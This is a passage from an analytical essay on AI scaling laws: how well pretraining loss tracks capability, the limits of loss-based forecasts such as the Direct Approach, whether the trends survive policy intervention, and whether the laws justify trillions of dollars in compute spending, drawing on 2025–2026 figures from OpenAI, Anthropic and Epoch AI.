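| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI measures these losses on its own unpublished code, which is easier to predict than ordinary text, so they are well below those in the classic studies. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes the method behind the best-known capability index. The method gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, choosing the values that best explain the results. Researchers can then compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. But the size of the gap between two models depends partly on the method's assumptions, so ten points near the bottom of the scale may not mean the same as ten points near the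 top.

GPT-4o and o1 are equally good at predicting code, but o1, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, scores 15.5 points higher. o3 had more of this training and gained another 6.5 points, while the loss hardly changed. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to oaoage.

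GPT-4.5, by contrast, had a much lower loss but a disappointing reception. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as a "research preview" and described it as its largest and most knowledgeable model so far. The company had put most of its effort into pretraining and had not trained GPT-4.5 to reason at length. On a test of short factual questions, GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% correctly, compared with 38% for GPT-4o and 15% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. On a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, it scored 37%, compared with 9% for GPT-4o and 87% for o3-mini.

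GPT-4.5 was also very expensive. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, respectively 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o. In April 2025, less than seven weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API in July. It recommended GPT-4.1, which it said was as good or better in many important respects and much cheaper and faster. Some paying ChatGPT users kept access to GPT-4.5 for longer.

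The figures don't support the claim that scaling had failed, though some people concluded this from GPT-4.5's commercial failure. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 was a reasoning model, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of lower loss. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower, a larger drop than OpenAI usually achieved in a year at the time, and it scored ten points higher. It failed commercially because reinforcement learning had added 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss. Premise 3 was true of GPT-4.5, but premise 5, that no available alternative is better, was false.

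Over a longer period, loss tracks capability even less closely. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and the later model was far more capable. Epoch AI estimates that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on its index rose by 14 points a year, but by only 6 points a year among models without reasoning training.

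OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in about February 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research organisation METR, find that it fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until then, and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, finds it striking how well loss still matches people's impressions of which models are best, even though loss doesn't measure success at any task.

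This fits Pachocki's argument that other training methods mostly harness the intelligence a model gains in pretraining. On this view, GPT-4.5 had abilities that nobody had yet drawn out. This interpretation is reasonable, but the maths results can't confirm it, because OpenAI was also improving its reinforcement learning over the same period. The measurements are also open to doubt. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, it tested them on a small amount of code, and newer models may have seen more code in training.

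Ivanov's comparison of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, separates the effect of loss from that of release date. Ivanov predicted each model's index score from its release date and its base model's loss, which together explained 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The results were similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which suggests that OpenAI's use of code is not a serious flaw. With only 19 models, the relative contributions of loss and date are uncertain, but both clearly matter.

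Lower loss makes a model more capable if everything else stays the same, but developers can also make a model more capable without lowering its loss. This is a problem for proposals to slow AI development by capping loss, and it makes forecasts based on loss alone less reliable.

### Turning loss into a forecast

The most ambitious attempt at such a forecast is the Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI published in 2023. They asked how much text a model could write before a judge could tell that no human had written it. They reasoned that if a model can write a whole scientific paper that an expert cannot distinguish from a real one, it can probably do the intellectual work such papers require.

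Reducible loss, the gap between the model and an ideal predictor, provides the link. Imagine a perfect judge who knows exactly how likely a human and the model each are to write any given token. The judge begins with even odds and updates them after every token. If a human wrote the text, the logarithm of the odds in favour of a human rises by the reducible loss per token, on average. The number of tokens the judge needs is therefore roughly

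K = ln(required odds) / (L − E)

where L is the model's loss and E is the floor. To be 90% sure, the judge needs odds of 9 to 1, and ln 9 is about 2.2. Chinchilla's reducible loss was about 0.25 on the published formula, so a perfect judge would need only about nine tokens. Human judges are much less sensitive, so Barnett and Besiroglu added a factor for how many more tokens they need.

Suppose human judges need ten times as many tokens as a perfect judge, and a paper has 5,000 tokens. The model then has to deceive a perfect judge for 500 tokens, which requires a reducible loss of 2.2 / 500, or 0.0044. Since reducible loss shrinks only as compute to the power −0.154, this takes about 10³⁵ FLOP, hundreds of billions of times Chinchilla's compute. With the corrected constants that Besiroglu and colleagues later fitted to the Chinchilla data, the estimate falls to about 3 × 10³² FLOP, several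 hundred times less. A modest correction to the curve changes the forecast this much because the method extends the curve so far beyond the data.

In 2024, Liu used the Direct Approach to estimate that training a model to write human-like scientific papers would cost about 200 years of world GDP, or around $22 quadrillion at that year's GDP of about $110 trillion. That is over two million times Bengio and colleagues' upper estimate of $10 billion for the next generation of training runs. Yet two years later, AI models were solving mathematical problems that human researchers had failed to solve.

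These results show that the estimate was a poor guide to when AI would contribute to research. They don't strictly refute it, because solving a problem is different from imitating human papers so well that no judge can tell. But a correct proof is useful to a mathematician even if its style reveals that a model wrote it. Barnett and Besiroglu recognised this and presented their method as giving an upper limit on the compute required, since a model might do useful work long before its writing became indistinguishable from a person's. The method also covers only pretraining, while reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving the problem, whether or not its answer resembles human text.

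An investor who read Liu's figure as a forecast would have concluded that automated research was far too expensive, and a regulator who did the same would have concluded that there was no hurry. Both would have read the loss curve correctly but been wrong about premise 3.

### Better for whom?

Loss and benchmark scores are averages, and an average can improve while some people gain little. Diaz and Madaio (2023), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, argue that this problem may grow with the dataset. A larger dataset usually includes text from more communities, which may disagree about what makes a good answer. A single measure of quality is then less likely to reflect what all of them value. For example, a model's replies might become more polite by most raters' standards while sounding colder or more evasive to people with different customs.

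This argument is mainly conceptual, and Diaz and Madaio did not show that larger models serve any particular group worse. It applies most strongly where people disagree about what counts as success, as they often do about good advice, fair moderation or appropriate humour. People rarely disagree about whether a program runs, so scaling can improve coding for nearly everyone who writes code.

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) measured some of these differences in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They trained 255 models with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP and tracked both the average loss and the gap between groups as compute increased. If the loss on one group's text falls as C^−0.05 and on another's as C^−0.04, both groups benefit. But the second group falls further behind in relative terms, because the ratio of its loss to the first group's grows by about 2% with every tenfold increase in compute.

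As models grew, gaps between academic subjects on MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions, shrank, but gaps between regional varieties of English grew or shrank depending on the size of the population that speaks them. These models were tiny by current standards, and a gap in loss doesn't necessarily mean an equal gap in usefulness, so we can't infer from these results how well a leading model serves speakers of a particular dialect. The results do show that a lower average loss doesn't establish that everyone benefits equally.

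Held, Hall and colleagues found a similar split among behaviours that people fear. Risks related to a model's capabilities and influence increased during pretraining, while risks from adversarial behaviour did not. Therefore, a government that wants to restrict large models because of one kind of risk can't rely on evidence about another.

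## Does the regularity survive being acted on?

Even if lower loss reliably brings a capability, a recommendation based on that pattern can fail, because acting on a pattern may change it. A falling barometer reliably predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. People who cite scaling laws to argue for spending more, restricting chips or stopping training need the pattern to hold after those changes are made.

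### Changing one thing and watching the other

The philosopher James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), calls a relation "invariant" under an intervention if it continues to hold when someone changes one of the quantities in it. A spring stretches in proportion to the weight hanging from it, and if you add weight, it stretches further by the predicted amount. The relation between a barometer's reading and a storm fails this test. A falling reading predicts a storm because air pressure drives both, so moving the needle by hand has no effect on the weather. A relation can also be invariant over only a limited range. A heavy enough weight will permanently deform the spring, but the rule is still a good guide for lighter ones.

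The relation between loss and compute is like the spring. Kaplan and colleagues, and later Hoffmann and colleagues, set the size of each model and the amount of text, so every point on their curves is the result of an intervention. The law is also conditional. With a given recipe, a certain amount of compute leads to a certain loss, whatever the reason for using it, so using more compute need not change the relation.

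Acting on a scaling law could still disturb the conditions under which it holds, for instance by using up the supply of fresh human text. The horizontal axis of a scaling curve also counts arithmetic operations, while investors pay in dollars. If one company doubles its chip budget, it gets about twice the compute, but if every company does so in the same year, chip prices may rise and each will get less than twice as much.

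California's schools ran into a problem of this kind. In the 1980s, researchers in Tennessee randomly assigned young pupils to small or normal-sized classes, and those in the small classes learned more. When California cut class sizes across the state in 1996, it had to find thousands of extra teachers and classrooms almost at once. Many of the new teachers were not fully qualified, and the results were disappointing. Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie discuss this case in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012) and argue that "it worked there" is not enough to support "it will work here". We also need to know that the action plays the same causal role in the new place and that the other things it depends on, which they call support factors, are present.

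A scaling law has support factors too, such as suitable data and engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together. A company or government that buys the chips but lacks these factors will not get the predicted loss. Success with one kind of task also may not carry over to another. Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in four measures of AI capability around the time reasoning models appeared. One measure, an index built from the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed none, and a single straight line fitted it best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that the speed-up may be missing there because developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks of that kind.

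### Trends made of decisions

In 1958, the economist A. W. Phillips showed that British wages had risen faster when unemployment was low, in data covering almost a century. Many economists concluded that a government could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. But workers and employers who expect inflation allow for it when they agree on wages, and in the 1970s several countries had high inflation and high unemployment together. Robert Lucas drew the general lesson in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that relations estimated from people's past behaviour depend partly on the policies those people expected, so a new policy can change the relations the government used to choose it.

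The Lucas critique hardly affects the relationship between loss and compute, since the way a network learns doesn't depend on anyone's expectations. But it applies fully to trends over time. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year because companies kept deciding to buy more, partly because they expected it to pay. A disappointing product, a shortage of electricity or a new law could change those decisions and therefore the growth rate.

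Trends in capability depend on even more decisions. According to Epoch AI, growth in the best score on its capability index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's measure of the length of tasks AI agents can complete sped up by 40% that October. Both accelerations roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. Over the same few months, developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and more compute when running their models, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

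The industry's trend can also hide large differences between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist separated the capability index by developer and found that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic sped up later because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. Many people instead credited AI coding agents helping with research, but nobody had explained OpenAI's speed-up that way, because agents were not good enough in 2024. The data are sparse and noisy, so nostalgebraist's account is only a plausible reading. If it is correct, the two accelerations were separate changes at two companies rather than two industry-wide ones.

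This is why the argument "the trend will continue, so we should invest" is often circular. If the trend depends on investment, the premise depends on people accepting the conclusion. The argument is fine for someone whose own choice has little effect on the trend. An electricity company deciding whether to build a power station, for example, can treat demand from AI developers as given. But the few companies whose budgets make up most of the trend can't treat it as given. They need the conditional relation to help them estimate what another $10 billion would achieve, and then they have to decide whether that is worth the money.

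The same mistake turns up in arguments against regulation. A forecast that AI will reach a certain capability by 2028 extends a trend from years with few restrictions, so it doesn't show that the capability would arrive by then despite restrictions, or that restricting it is pointless. A restriction might fail because developers elsewhere would carry on, but that needs a separate argument.

Goodhart's law describes a related problem. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down when officials use them to control something. For example, test scores are a reasonable guide to what pupils know until a school's funding depends on them and teachers start drilling pupils for the test. With scaling laws, the weak point is the link between loss and capability. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks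 in basing a limit on it, partly because developers could game it.

### Moore's law

Moore's law is the best-known case of a trend that people helped to make true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. The trend held approximately for decades after that, although nothing in physics required it.

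A new generation of chips needs better machines for printing circuits, purer chemicals, and new testing equipment, mostly from different companies. In the 1990s, the US Semiconductor Industry Association began publishing a roadmap of what each kind of supplier would have to achieve, and by when, for chips to keep improving on schedule. The roadmap later became an international project. Companies that expected their rivals to meet the schedule had to meet it too, and Moore came to call his law a self-fulfilling prophecy.

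Keeping to the schedule also became much harder. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The pace held because the industry kept increasing its research effort.

A self-fulfilling target can be a sensible way to coordinate, so none of this shows that the industry was irrational. In a simple example, one company makes machines for printing circuits and another makes the chemicals they use. Each has to spend 100 to prepare for the next generation of chips, and each will earn 250 if both are ready on time and nothing otherwise. Investing is worthwhile only if the other company is more than 40% likely to be ready, because 100 / 250 = 0.4. If each company puts the chance at 30%, neither invests, and both miss a profit of 150. A roadmap that both companies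 trust might raise both estimates to 80%, which would make the expected profit from investing 0.8 × 250 − 100, or 100. Both would then invest, so their belief in the forecast would be correct and would also be what made it come true.

But a roadmap can't make every forecast come true. The 2001 edition projected processors running at more than 10 gigahertz by 2010. Clock speeds levelled off at around 3 to 4 gigahertz because faster chips produced too much heat, and no agreement between companies could change that. The product must also be worth making. If the chips in the example had brought each company only 80, both would have lost money by following the roadmap.

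Scaling laws now help AI developers, chipmakers and power companies coordinate in a similar way. A developer may reasonably take them as a sign that its suppliers will be ready for a larger training run. They are much weaker evidence that customers will pay for the result, and people who bear the risks of the technology never agreed to the plan.

### The curves nobody paid for

A shared plan also draws money away from anything outside it. Sara Hooker argues in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't the best idea. Deep neural networks are one of her examples. Researchers had worked out most of the key methods by the end of the 1980s, but the networks need vast numbers of parallel multiplications, which ordinary processors handled badly. The breakthrough came when researchers began to use graphics chips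 developed for video games. In 2012, one team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary processors and four graphics chips.

The winning approach also ends up with most of the evidence. Transformers run well on graphics chips, so companies have paid to train them at every scale up to the largest. Most alternatives have no comparable record, which then looks like a reason not to fund them. A hypothetical new method might have twice the transformer's reducible loss at 10²⁰ FLOP, but a loss that falls as C^−0.20 instead of C^−0.15. The ratio between the two losses would shrink as C^−0.05, so the new method would need 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute to catch up. That is about 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training runs in early 2026. In every smaller run, the new method would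 have a higher loss than the transformer, despite being the better long-term choice.

Scaling laws partly solve this problem because they let researchers compare slopes as well as losses. In this example, runs between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ FLOP might reveal the steeper slope for a tiny fraction of the cost of a leading model. However, Kaplan and colleagues drew badly wrong conclusions about model size from small runs, and the comparison is cheap only if existing chips can run the new method efficiently. If the new method uses 5% of a chip's capacity where a transformer uses 50%, every test costs ten times as much. So when a company says it knows of no better alternative to a larger transformer, this may be true mainly because hardly anyone has paid to test the alternatives.

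### The break in OpenAI's loss

The difference between a law and a trend matters a good deal in the dispute over why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in February 2026. On November 24, two days after Pachocki published the losses, Cotra and Denain plotted the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5 against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year on the first line and about 0.156 a year on the second, which is 7.1 times as steep. They left out a newer, unreleased internal OpenAI model. The later rate is four to ten times the earlier one, depending on the fitting method, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

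If loss drives capability, capabilities should have started to improve faster at about the same time, but neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's shows such a change. In a December 5 research note, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a possible explanation. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, as o1 and GPT-4o did, and OpenAI's models have varied in how much of their progress came from this and how much from lower loss. One source of progress may therefore have slowed as the other sped up, leaving the overall trend fairly straight. As Techkoll points out, METR reviews research notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

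That explains why the indices did not bend, but not why the loss did. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) objected that METR had left out the most ordinary explanation, that OpenAI was catching up. By this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model called Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then use chips it had accumulated in the meantime (a "compute overhang") for several larger runs in quick succession. From the labels on OpenAI's chart, gw guesses that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, long enough for a very large run, which usually takes three or four months. gw doesn't insist that this is true but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat".

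A rough calculation suggests that catching up could have an effect of about the right size. The table uses Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050 and starts from a loss of 0.90, close to GPT-4o's.

| Growth in training compute, with the same recipe | Fall in loss from 0.90 |
|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 0.022 (OpenAI's annual rate before the break) |
| 5-fold (a typical year for the largest models) | 0.070 |
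| 25-fold (two such years at once) | 0.134 |
| 45-fold | 0.156 (OpenAI's annual rate after the break) |

On these figures, the years before 2026 were unusually slow. Two years of postponed growth would then produce about ten months of decline at the new rate, roughly as long as the steep part of the trend had lasted by early December. The exponent comes from different text and a formula without a floor, so the match may be partly luck. The calculation also ignores improvements to the training recipe, which should have lowered the loss further.

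Anthropic's figures fit this account fairly well. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their losses aren't comparable. gw's claim that OpenAI failed to scale up for two years is a little too strong, because OpenAI did scale up once, with GPT-4.5, before going back to models with higher losses.

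Another possible explanation is that AI systems are speeding up the research itself. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data look like something automated researchers could find by testing one dataset after another. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph comes from how the company measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

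These explanations lead to different forecasts. If OpenAI was catching up, its loss should fall more slowly once it has used its spare chips and its backlog of ideas, because sustaining the decline with the same recipe would require compute to grow about 45-fold a year. If AI is speeding up research, the steep decline could continue or even accelerate. If the measurements are at fault, the break may be weak evidence of either catch-up or faster research. Extending the line at 0.156 a year assumes that whatever caused the break will continue.

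OpenAI could narrow the possibilities by plotting the same losses against training compute, as Raschka would like. If the models from before and after the break lie on one curve, OpenAI has mostly been using more compute. If the later models lie well below the earlier models' curve, OpenAI has also improved its recipe, though the plot would not show whether people or AI systems found the improvements.

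## Do scaling laws justify spending trillions on compute?

Even if OpenAI improves how it trains its models, it will probably need many more chips to keep their loss falling at the recent pace. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to data centres, leases and energy, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Scaling laws helped persuade people that such sums were sensible. But the laws relate compute to loss, and don't predict how much money a more capable model will bring in, which an investor needs to know.

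### The argument for spending more

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the best-known version of the argument in *Three Observations* (2025). He made these claims about the economics of AI:

1. A model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of what goes into training and running it, mainly training compute, data, and compute at the time of use.
2. The cost of using AI of a given level falls about tenfold every 12 months.
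3. The social and economic value of steadily increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", meaning that it grows faster than by a constant factor at each step.

Altman therefore saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the same pattern in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. In his example, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. He thought another tenfold increase in spending might be the difference between the skill of an undergraduate and that of someone with a PhD.

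The claim about intelligence goes further than any scaling law. The classic laws predict a model's loss, and whether each tenfold increase in compute brings an equal improvement depends on whether we measure it in percentage or absolute terms. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent and a starting loss of 3, three successive tenfold increases lower the loss by 0.33, 0.29 and 0.26, which are equal percentage reductions but shrinking absolute ones. Altman also wrote that developers can apparently spend "arbitrary amounts of money" and get predictable gains, but no finite set of measurements could show this.

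His example of falling prices is doubtful too. He said that the price per token dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, but OpenAI's published prices fell only 6- to 12-fold between those models. A 150-fold drop fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller and weaker model. Prices did fall quickly, which can help investors because customers buy more when AI is cheap, but can also hurt them because a developer can't charge high prices for an old model for long.

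### What each step has to be worth

Suppose Altman is right that every tenfold increase in spending buys an equal step in capability. Training runs costing $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion are then one step apart. If S is the number of steps above the $1 billion run and V(S) is what the model earns in billions of dollars, then

earnings per dollar = V(S) / 10^S

This stays constant only if V rises tenfold with every step. The table shows the results for a $1 billion model that earns $2 billion, and for its successors, under three assumptions about value.

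| Cost of the run | Value doubles each step | Value rises tenfold each step | Value rises 2-fold, then 4-fold, then 8-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| $10 billion | $4 billion | $20 billion | $4 billion |
| $100 billion | $8 billion | $200 billion | $16 billion |
| $1 trillion | $16 billion | $2 trillion | $128 billion |

Value that doubles at each step grows exponentially, but the investor still loses money on the $10 billion run. The investor also loses money in the last column, where value grows super-exponentially, as Altman says it does. If that column continued, a run costing $100 trillion, nearly as much as the world produces in a year, would earn about $66 trillion. Super-exponential growth in value eventually overtakes tenfold growth in cost, but investors need that to happen before they run out of money.

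So even if all three observations are true, Altman's conclusion doesn't follow. He needs the more precise claim that value will rise at least tenfold with each step over the range that companies can afford. That claim is part of premise 4, that the outcome is worth the cost, and we can't infer it from a scaling curve.

Better algorithms reduce the cost of a step for competitors too. If they cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of three each year, a rival can match a $10 billion model for about $3.3 billion after one year and $1.1 billion after two. The first developer has to earn most of its money from the model before rivals can match it so cheaply.

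Amodei explained how a company could lose more money every year and still be a good investment. In an August 2025 interview with Stripe co-founder John Collison, he suggested thinking of each model as a separate business. In his example, a company spends $100 million training a model in 2023, and the model earns $200 million in 2024. The company also spends $1 billion in 2024 on a second model, which earns $2 billion in 2025, and $10 billion in 2025 on a third. Its annual loss grows from $100 million to $800 million and then to $8 billion, although each of the first two models earned twice what it cost.

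This is a reasonable way to think about the financial losses, but it assumes that value rises tenfold with each model. The latest model also matters more than all the others, because it costs about nine times as much as its predecessors combined. If the first two models succeeded but the $10 billion model earned only $4 billion, the three together would have cost $11.1 billion and earned $6.2 billion. A bigger model can disappoint customers even when its prediction loss falls, as GPT-4.5 did.

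Amodei seems well aware of this. In a podcast interview in February 2026, he said a company that bought enough compute for tenfold annual revenue growth could go bankrupt if that growth came a year late.

### The scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that scaling has been both very impressive and very inefficient. He defines a model's accuracy, a, as one divided by its loss. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, accuracy grows as the 20th root of compute, so the compute needed for a given accuracy is

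C = k × a²⁰

where k is a constant. Computer scientists usually consider a problem practical if the resources it needs grow as a low power of its size, rarely above the third. Doubling accuracy takes about a million times the compute. Ord told the podcast 80,000 Hours that developers had managed this once, but that after another one or two doublings it would probably be "game over". Better algorithms don't remove the difficulty, in his view, because they lower k and leave the exponent unchanged.

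The exponent of 20 makes scaling look worse than it is, because Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no floor below which loss cannot fall. Hoffmann and colleagues' fit has one, and the exponent for the reducible loss, the part above the floor, is only about 6.5. A floor would also make the curve bend on a logarithmic graph however well the models were learning, so the bend does not support Ord's view that Hoffmann and colleagues' results are even worse than those from 2020. An exponent of 6.5 is still high, so his basic point about diminishing returns holds.

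The best reply comes from Ord himself. Customers don't pay for accuracy as he defines it, and the money a model earns could grow much faster than its accuracy. A tenfold increase in compute raises accuracy by about 12%, so returns stay constant if a model that is 12% more accurate is worth ten times as much. That sounds absurd at first, but it can happen when a job has many steps. Suppose an agent has to get 50 steps right in a row:

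| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

Going from 90% to 95% makes the agent about 15 times as likely to finish, and going from 95% to 99% makes it about eight times as likely. Beyond 99%, little is left to gain, so the next tenfold rise in value has to come from longer jobs or new kinds of work. The investment argument continues to hold only if such opportunities keep appearing.

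Ord thinks people such as Amodei found the scaling laws exciting because there was so much room to spend more. A big company could afford runs thousands of times larger than any before, and the prize might be AI that could do more than half of all human work. If each model earned enough to pay for the next, a company could continue until it ran short of power, chips or data. It might also build AI systems that could improve themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that such self-improvement is now Anthropic's core business plan. The plan may work, but the argument for it depends on how well AI can do research, which a curve relating loss to compute doesn't measure.

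### What companies are spending and earning

IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese report on Bloomberg's count, puts the commitments of five companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, at $1.3 trillion in future lease payments and $1.9 trillion in other purchases. Alphabet has committed the most, at over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta follows with over $800 billion, almost half of it for data-centre leases that have not yet begun, with payments over up to 30 years. Bloomberg's count includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as consumer gadgets at Meta and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon, and leaves out existing leases and debts.

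*Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) put expected spending for 2026 at $745 billion. In October, Fortune reported plans of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. Alphabet and Meta, two of the most profitable companies in the world, now spend more cash than they bring in. Oracle was the first big technology company to do so because of AI data centres, and it expects to generate cash again by 2028.

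Suppose the companies have to recover $745 billion over five years, roughly the useful life of a chip, and their investors want a return of 10% a year. The companies would need to earn about $197 billion a year after running costs. If they spend another $745 billion each year, they would need to earn nearly $1 trillion a year by the fifth year. These estimates are rough and probably too high, because buildings and power connections last longer than chips.

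Some of this spending would make sense without scaling laws, because data centres also run existing models for paying customers. A company with more demand than it can serve has a good reason to buy chips even if it never trains a larger model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $2 billion on running models for users. Most of the rest paid for research and experiments, and only a small part paid for the final training runs of released models.

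Anthropic's revenue is the best evidence so far of what customers will pay. It was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), a report on the prospectus Anthropic filed before a planned share sale. The company's net loss of $80.7 billion was one of the largest ever for half a year, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, recorded because the company's notes had become more valuable. Its operating loss was $693 million, and its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash, though it told investors to expect rising costs and further losses.

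In SiliconANGLE's *The hidden threat in Anthropic’s prospectus* (2026), the technology analyst Jason Bloomberg warns that investors may be wrong to expect AI to become cheaper per unit as companies grow, as ordinary software and cloud computing do. Anthropic's recent finances are some evidence against this. Its compute and infrastructure costs fell from 160% of revenue in 2025 to 48% in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. But the ratio would also fall if Anthropic raised its prices or was slow to obtain new chips, so it doesn't measure the cost of each answer.

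Growth then slowed. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. He calls this disappointing by Anthropic's standards and blames it partly on strong competition from OpenAI. The adjusted operating margin, which leaves out costs such as paying staff in shares, fell from 19% to 11% over the same period.

Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it currently earns. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that a September draft of the prospectus included $518 billion of compute commitments that Anthropic largely could not cancel. 虎嗅网 puts the figure in the final version at more than $530 billion over eight to ten years, and Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion in all. Spread evenly, $530 billion is $53 billion to $66 billion a year. If compute stays at 48% of revenue, Anthropic needs annual revenue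 of $110 billion to $138 billion, about twice its third-quarter pace. Spending $800 billion over the same period would require about three times that pace. Anthropic has just grown more than tenfold in a year, so it could plausibly reach either level.

These commitments also overlap with the $3 trillion. Anthropic has agreements worth about $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, and those companies are counting on such customers to pay for their own data centres. If Anthropic's growth stalled, its suppliers would suffer too, so an investor who owns shares in all four companies has spread the risk less than it seems.

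Buyers of Anthropic's shares need more than that. Before the public filing, the investment research company PitchBook (2026) calculated that a $965 billion valuation required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with 40% to 50% of it left after the direct cost of providing the service. Revenue would have to grow by 50% to 60% a year from its third-quarter pace. If less than 35% of revenue were left after direct costs, the company would be worth 70% to 81% less. The press has since reported that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

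The results show that customers want the models companies have already trained, contrary to predictions that large language models would never find a market. They are weaker evidence about the return on the next increase in training compute. Anthropic's revenue grew as its models improved through both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and as it found new customers, so the total doesn't show how much revenue a tenfold increase in training compute added. Revenue also can't keep growing tenfold for long. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue amounts to about $67 billion a year, and three tenfold increases would bring it to $67 trillion, more than half of what the whole world produced in 2024. Many more would require a much larger world economy, which Altman does expect.

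### The critics and what has happened since

In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024), Gaël Varoquaux, Sasha Luccioni and Meredith Whittaker argue that demand for compute is growing faster than performance, which makes AI expensive and increases its environmental footprint. They also point out that small models do as well as large ones on many useful tasks, such as making predictions from tables of data. In their view, the race to build larger models draws attention away from fields like health and education, and concentrates power in the few companies that can afford it.

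The paper is right that compute grows faster than performance, and Ord's calculation supports this. But whether the cost is unreasonable depends on what the performance is worth, and Anthropic's customers have valued it much more highly than the paper would suggest. The argument about small models has held up better. A hospital predicting which patients will miss their appointments gains little from a model that can prove theorems. The $3 trillion committed by five companies is clear evidence of concentration.

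In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. For example, Aya 23, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, outperforms BLOOM, a 2022 model with 176 billion. She expects more progress from better data, extra computation when a model is used, and systems that learn by interacting with the world.

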